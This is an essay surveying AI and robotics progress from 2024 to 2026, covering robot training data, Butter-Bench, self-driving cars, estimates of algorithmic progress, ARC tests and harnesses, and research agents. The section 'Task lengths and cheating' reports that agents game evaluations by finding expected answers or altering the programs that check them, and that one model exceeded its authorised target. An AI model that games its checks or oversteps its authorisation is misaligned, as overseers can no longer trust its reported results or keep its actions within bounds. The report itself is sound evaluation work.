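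Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doubts that anyone will soon recover precise finger movements from flat pictures. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), from a team called DeepCybo, took all the physical data for its first stage of training from videos of people, including estimates of how their hands moved. Its model of 8 billion weights averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical scenes, about level with GPT-6 Astra. However, the team gives only examples of the movements the model produces, and it added robot recordings in a later stage of training. The result is therefore stronger evidence that video teaches a model about physical scenes than that it teaches a robot to act in them.

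A learned world model offers another kind of practice, because it simulates the consequences of an action without an engineer writing down the physics. General Intuition, a company that collects recordings from video games, helped train one called MIRA on 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League. ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine, reports that MIRA simulates a four-player match at 20 frames a second and responds to the players' key presses. An AI can crash a simulated car repeatedly without physical damage. But a world model can only be as accurate as its recordings allow, and recordings of Rocket League don't show how a wet glass slips.

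π0.7 uses the same idea more modestly. Its image model generates a picture of the next goal, and the robot's own model determines the movements. In one test, researchers asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training data only included moving food from a fridge to a microwave. The pictures were critical to its success.

### Whether robots have scaling laws

Generalist AI's *GEN-0* reports that more data reliably makes robots better, which would make spending on recordings a safer investment. Models trained on more data before they specialised succeeded more often on real robots, even with only 5.6 hours of practice on the particular task. Models with fewer than 7 billion weights stopped improving as data was added, while larger ones continued to improve. These are the company's own claims about tasks it chose, but they fit the smooth improvement that Zholus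 and colleagues found in models that predict robot video.

The variety of a robot's training data matters as well as the amount. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the most varied fifth of their data and another without a random fifth. The first model did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of data.

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who designs tests for household robots, is less encouraging about how much data robots need to handle variety. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says that each step towards generalisation seems to take ten times as much data. If he is right, three more steps would raise GEN-1's 57 years of data to 57,000 years.

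Goldberg's answer is to have robots collect data while doing commercial work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of recordings in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That averages about 500 packages per hour of recording. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, so they succeed more than 99% of the time but still need people nearby. They combine learned models with older engineering methods based on geometry and physics. Goldberg thinks companies will need the older methods until there is enough data to replace them.

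A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in one year. But few people will buy a general-purpose robot before it is useful, and companies need the data to make it useful. Starting with narrow jobs avoids this problem, but a robot would probably learn little about making a bed from 22 years of parcel data.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligence develops through acting, thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. Tesla and Figure want to train humanoid robots on videos of people working. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks says he expects these robots to remain clumsy because the videos leave out touch.

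He points out that the great successes of machine learning, in speech recognition, image recognition and language, all relied on data that engineers already knew how to record and prepare. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Yet the hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and the muscles and tendons also sense force.

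Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. But she does light a match, so fingertip sensation is not strictly necessary for the task. She could still feel forces in her muscles, however, and had learned to handle things with working fingertips, so the comparison with robots isn't entirely fair.

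Some researchers collect touch data. Brooks describes a glove from MIT that holds a robot hand about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records its contact with objects through touch sensors, while the wearer feels forces at the joints.

The best answer to Brooks comes from a test he cites himself. Holson, who works with him at the robot company Robust.AI, had proposed 15 household tasks for humanoid robots, and Brooks used them to show how far robots fell short of any eight-year-old. Within months, Scientific American reports, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them. Using only cameras, its robot spread peanut butter and put a key in a lock, two tasks that Holson had thought would require a sense of force. A camera on the wrist can show the rubber fingers bending or the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can infer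 the force from that.

So video contains more information about force than Brooks allowed, at least when the camera is close to the fingers. Video can't help a robot find keys in a pocket, and Holson says nobody yet knows how robots will do that. Each task also took hundreds of demonstrations, and he warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He lowered his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

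Brooks forecast that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. These results weaken his reason for the forecast but don't refute it, because a demonstration isn't a product and spreading peanut butter doesn't require a humanoid robot.

### Language models in robot bodies

To do housework, a robot has to decide where to go and what to do there, as well as handle objects. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested these decisions separately by using language models to control a wheeled robot with no arms. The overall task was to deliver butter. The model could look through the camera, read a map, choose a destination and exchange messages with people, while ordinary navigation software handled the driving.

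Each model tried each task five times. Three people then controlled the same robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building in advance.

| Task | Best score by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved | 0% | 100% |
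| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and people averaged 95%. A version of Gemini that Google trained specially for robots averaged 27%. Sharrock and colleagues attribute even the 60% for route planning to luck, because the models chose points in a straight line through walls until the robot drifted around a corner. Grok 4 announced one delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later.

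People succeeded with the same machine, so these failures have little to do with its motors or fingers. But the models all date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

A slightly newer model did well at a simpler job. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 control of a small two-wheeled robot and told it to find and touch a toy penguin. After each move, the model received a new photograph and could go forwards, go backwards or turn. It touched the penguin in four of five trials; in the other, the robot got stuck on a table leg it couldn't feel. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it succeeded twice, partly succeeded once and failed twice.

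In one trial, the robot drove forward until the penguin disappeared from view. GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin must be to the left and turned the robot that way. In another trial, the robot hit the penguin, reversed to check whether it had fallen, and hit it again. The robot also approached in inefficient spirals and once switched to a different penguin in the background.

Spinelli and Martins take this as evidence that a model can gain some physical understanding without a body. That seems right, though OpenAI has not published its training data in full, so outsiders cannot be sure that it contained nothing about controlling robots. The success rate is also very uncertain, since four successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 99%. The trials also had no human baseline.

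### A teenager's driving lessons

Self-driving cars are the most developed example of robots in public places. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. They operate at level 4, which means they drive themselves only in certain areas and conditions. LeCun asks for level 5, the next level up.

Within those areas, the cars appear to drive well. Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is the company's own study, although a scientific journal published it. The cars still request human help in unfamiliar situations. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested confirmation from remote staff at once that some stopped in the road.

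LeCun's objection that machines learn too slowly holds up better than any claim that they can't drive. Holson points out that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Part of those 15 years went into making the cars reliable enough to sell rides, a standard that a learner with an instructor doesn't have to meet. Still, no car company has taught a car to drive in anything close to the 20 hours of lessons a teenager needs.

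### Hardware, data or intelligence

Letting a person control a robot can show whether its body is holding it back. In Butter-Bench, people did far better than the models at controlling the same robot, so the models' decisions were the problem. A self-driving car's body isn't the problem either, because its wheels and brakes work well for a human driver.

Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold a shirt with a large two-armed robot that neither they nor the model π0.7 had used for folding before. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. Human intelligence gave the operators almost no advantage, probably because they had to use the same clumsy grippers as the model and lacked a normal sense of touch. This supports Brooks's view that hands matter. But these were the operators' first attempts, and they would presumably have improved with practice,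 while the model would have needed more training.

A lack of data only partly explains what robots cannot yet do. A ten-year-old has been awake for about 50,000 hours, a tenth of what GEN-1 trained on, and Goldberg's 100,000 years equal the waking hours of about 17,500 such childhoods. If a robot needs that much experience to do a child's chores, it is short of data largely because it learns slowly. Brooks could reply that the child's hours are better because they include touch and the results of the child's own actions. Better learning methods or better sensors could bring progress, and neither explanation implies that robots have reached a limit of machine intelligence.

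## What produced the gains of 2024 to 2026

Language models improved much faster than robots between 2024 and 2026, and most sides of the argument cite the improvement as evidence for their view. Developers used more compute, adopted new methods and built many more training environments at the same time, so the improvement alone doesn't show which change mattered most. Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that it grew about fivefold a year for the largest training runs. Researchers have to infer the quality of a method from how well models perform for the compute they use.

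### How researchers measure better methods

The usual approach is to ask how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a single scale for weak and strong models, because most tests are too easy for some models and too hard for others. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, and fitted them to an S-shaped curve:

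score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α sets how steeply the score rises. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b covers everything else, including methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

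The result depends heavily on k. A lower k means that added compute improves capability less, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and progress by a factor of about 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of about 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher figure the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. That minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold. As a check, the analysis compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer model, released seven and a half months after the older one, performed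 better with about a tenth of the training compute.

Some of the individual results are absurd. At one capability level, the required compute appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached it first with an enormous training run and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. MIRI's analyst estimated an overall fall of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. A commenter who attacked the statistical method still forecast a similar fall, 13-fold, over the following year.

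The 60-fold figure also describes developers catching up with existing models. Once one company has built a capable model, others can train smaller models on its answers, a shortcut the first company didn't have. The rate of catch-up therefore shows how quickly the computing power needed to reproduce an existing ability falls, which matters to governments that want to control dangerous models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on that problem, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The low end comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered 2012 to 2023 and left out everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

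In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a best guess that better methods increase effective compute 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If compute itself grows fivefold a year, it accounts for 70% of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) at the bottom of that range, 41% at the best guess and 29% at the top. We can't tell from these measurements whether compute or better methods contributed more.

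### Companies choose how much compute to use

All these estimates compare models that companies chose to build, and those choices may bias the results, as Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If companies with better methods also tend to use more data and compute, some of the gains from their methods are wrongly attributed to the extra resources, and the estimates are too low. If companies with worse methods compensate by using more data and compute, the estimates are too high. In a simulation where the true rate of progress was 45% a year, a moderate positive correlation between the quality of methods and the resources used produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a moderate negative correlation produced one of 93%.

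There is some evidence for the second kind. A replication of the Chinchilla experiments, which held methods fixed, found an exponent of about 0.37 for training data, while the 2024 study inferred only 0.04 from published models. Taken at face value, the difference means the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold, so a tripling each year would become a gain of about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. But it shows that even "several times a year", the phrase Ho prefers to an exact number, depends on an assumption about how companies behave.

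### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years. Most saved less than half the compute. Together they made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so their benefits partly overlapped. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

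Much of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold when the researchers set an easy target for the loss, and 29-fold when they set a harder one that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers, and the Chinchilla correction multiplies that by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. The 2024 study had attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer.

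This makes the dispute between compute and algorithms much less clear-cut. A company that spent a 2023 budget on LSTMs would have wasted most of it, but a laboratory that adopted the transformer and never trained anything large would have gained little. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods produced a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that chips would have gained under Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

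Measured progress can also continue when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models show no growth against ordinary transformers because they always remain twice as efficient.

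The 352-fold figure is uncertain because the researchers trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Their study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

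### How much came from better data

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba's Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic data, including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 may do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

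Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better training recipes. They took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. Better text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate effects.

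These models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large networks, which have room for mediocre text. They also point out that new designs let developers train much larger networks without the training breaking down, a benefit that a small-scale comparison can't detect. They say reinforcement learning produced so many of the last two years' gains that the initial training on text is no longer the most important question. Developers publish little about how much compute reinforcement learning uses, so 2024 to 2026 is the hardest period to divide up in this way.

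### What the ARC puzzles test

Chollet's ARC tests are a useful case because he designed them to reward learning over stored knowledge. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, every red square might fall until it lands on something. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one helps little with the next.

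The second version, ARC-AGI-2, combines several rules in one puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released the third in March 2026. This version replaces the grids with short games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the designers wanted to measure how efficiently people and machines learn by comparing how many actions they need.

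| Test | Date | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3% | Best model tested |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | 24% | Winner of a contest with limited compute |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | 38% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | 54% | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Above 90% | Best model tested |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Best model tested |
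| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, depending on the software around it |

The refinement loop came from the company Poetiq. Its system repeatedly changed a candidate program and used feedback to decide what to try next. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts its cost at about $30 a puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5. The paper also finds such loops in most of the top systems of 2025. This is Turing's variation and selection again, and it works here because every puzzle comes with examples that a computer can check.

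A much smaller system also did well on the early tests. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights. It guesses the output grid, then repeatedly improves the guess by passing it through the same network. It scored 45% on the first ARC test and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than several language models thousands of times its size. This is good evidence that a suitable method can replace a great deal of compute on one kind of problem. But the network was trained on ARC puzzles and many altered copies of them, and it can't do anything else, while a language model can also work on law, chemistry and programming.

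### The argument from flat scores

In April 2025, some sceptics cited results on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark to argue that AGI was nowhere near. Every GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 had scored about zero, even though training compute had grown by a factor of roughly 100,000. The sceptics said performance on tasks that models found difficult had stayed flat rather than improving exponentially.

That line turned sharply upwards within about a year. The formula from Ho and colleagues shows why a flat line was weak evidence that progress had stalled. Suppose a model's capability rises steadily, so that α(C − D) goes from −6 to −4, −2, 0 and 2. Its scores are 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The first two scores alone suggest almost no progress, although capability was rising as fast then as it did later. The designers had also chosen puzzles that the models of the time couldn't solve, which partly explains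 the scores near zero.

The sceptics had already said that a high score would show only a modest step towards AGI, and that even 100% wouldn't prove a machine had it. The jump to over 90% therefore removes one of their reasons for doubt but doesn't refute their conclusion. The jump may also partly reflect targeted training, because once a test becomes famous, developers can train on thousands of similar puzzles.

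### What the harness adds

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on the state of the game, sends back the model's moves and controls what the model can use from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model save notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts a long history so that the model can keep using it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000.

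OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compact its history. The low scores of the spring were therefore partly a result of models losing their earlier reasoning as they played.

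The harness can matter more than how much the model reasons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than at full reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects a comparison that spread widely, including in its own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing the models, but 99.9% seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players aren't made to forget their reasoning between moves.

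Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Counting actions comes close to measuring efficiency as Chollet defines it, but it leaves out knowledge gained in training, and Astra was trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls the model a "meaningful step change", both in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to solve them. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, does not claim that Astra is AGI. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, a nearly perfect score on one set of games is not enough, and people still need to try devising other tests. If those tests could include robots, household chores would already qualify as easy for people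 and hard for AI.

### Task lengths and cheating

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four during 2024. Their own index shows a similar acceleration that year, beginning a few months before the first reasoning models came out.

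METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon shows how much such a measurement can depend on how cheating is scored. An agent cheats if it gets credit for a task without doing it, for instance by finding the expected answer or altering the program that checks its work. The horizon is 11 hours if such runs count as failures, but can exceed 270 hours if they don't. At one doubling every four months, the gap equals about 18 months of progress. METR does not consider the result robust.

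Reinforcement learning can encourage such cheating because it rewards whatever raises the score. Finding a flaw in a checker takes some skill, but not the skill the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI says that in one of its tests, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. If outside testers confirm this, estimates for newer models may depend less on how cheating is treated.

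### Research without a reliable score

Research is a harder test of generality, because no program can check whether a finding is interesting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is a small sample, and the leading conferences also reject most papers by people. Still, as their training would lead one to expect, the agents did well at running experiments, which computers can check, and badly at producing a result that experts accept.

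*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents on a narrower task, improving a small language model. It examines 16 attempts in which an agent changed its training algorithm. Fourteen began with supervised fine-tuning, the standard method of training on example answers, and 15 of the 35 later switches went back to it. Changing methods sometimes improved the model and sometimes made it worse. The researchers also tested having a person review the plan or tell the agent once, partway through, to change strategy. Choosing what to try next is a large part of research, and these agents often returned to a familiar method.

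### How far each position can claim the credit

Supporters of more compute can fairly argue that the transformer would have been of little use without enormous training runs. But scaling up the older training method would not have been enough, since GPT-4.5 was a very large model and still scored about zero on ARC-AGI-2. Reasoning models made the difference, and although they use a lot of compute, researchers first had to work out how to train them.

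People who think AGI needs better algorithms can claim reasoning as a new method, but it is not one of the methods that LeCun, Marcus or Byrnes said was missing. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing the rules as logic and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. A language model's working therefore included both the symbols Marcus wanted and the world models LeCun wanted. Astra did not show continual learning, because the harness keeps its notes and reasoning only until the game ends.

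The engineering position best explains the gains of these two years, because reinforcement learning in training environments produced much of the improvement. It is still weakest on work that no program can score. If skills carried over fully to such work, the agents' research should have satisfied the original authors more often than it did.

Nothing in this period suggests that progress on mental tasks required a body. Astra learned the games by acting in them and observing the results, which fits the view that a learner needs to interact with something, but its environment consisted of a screen and a short list of permitted moves.
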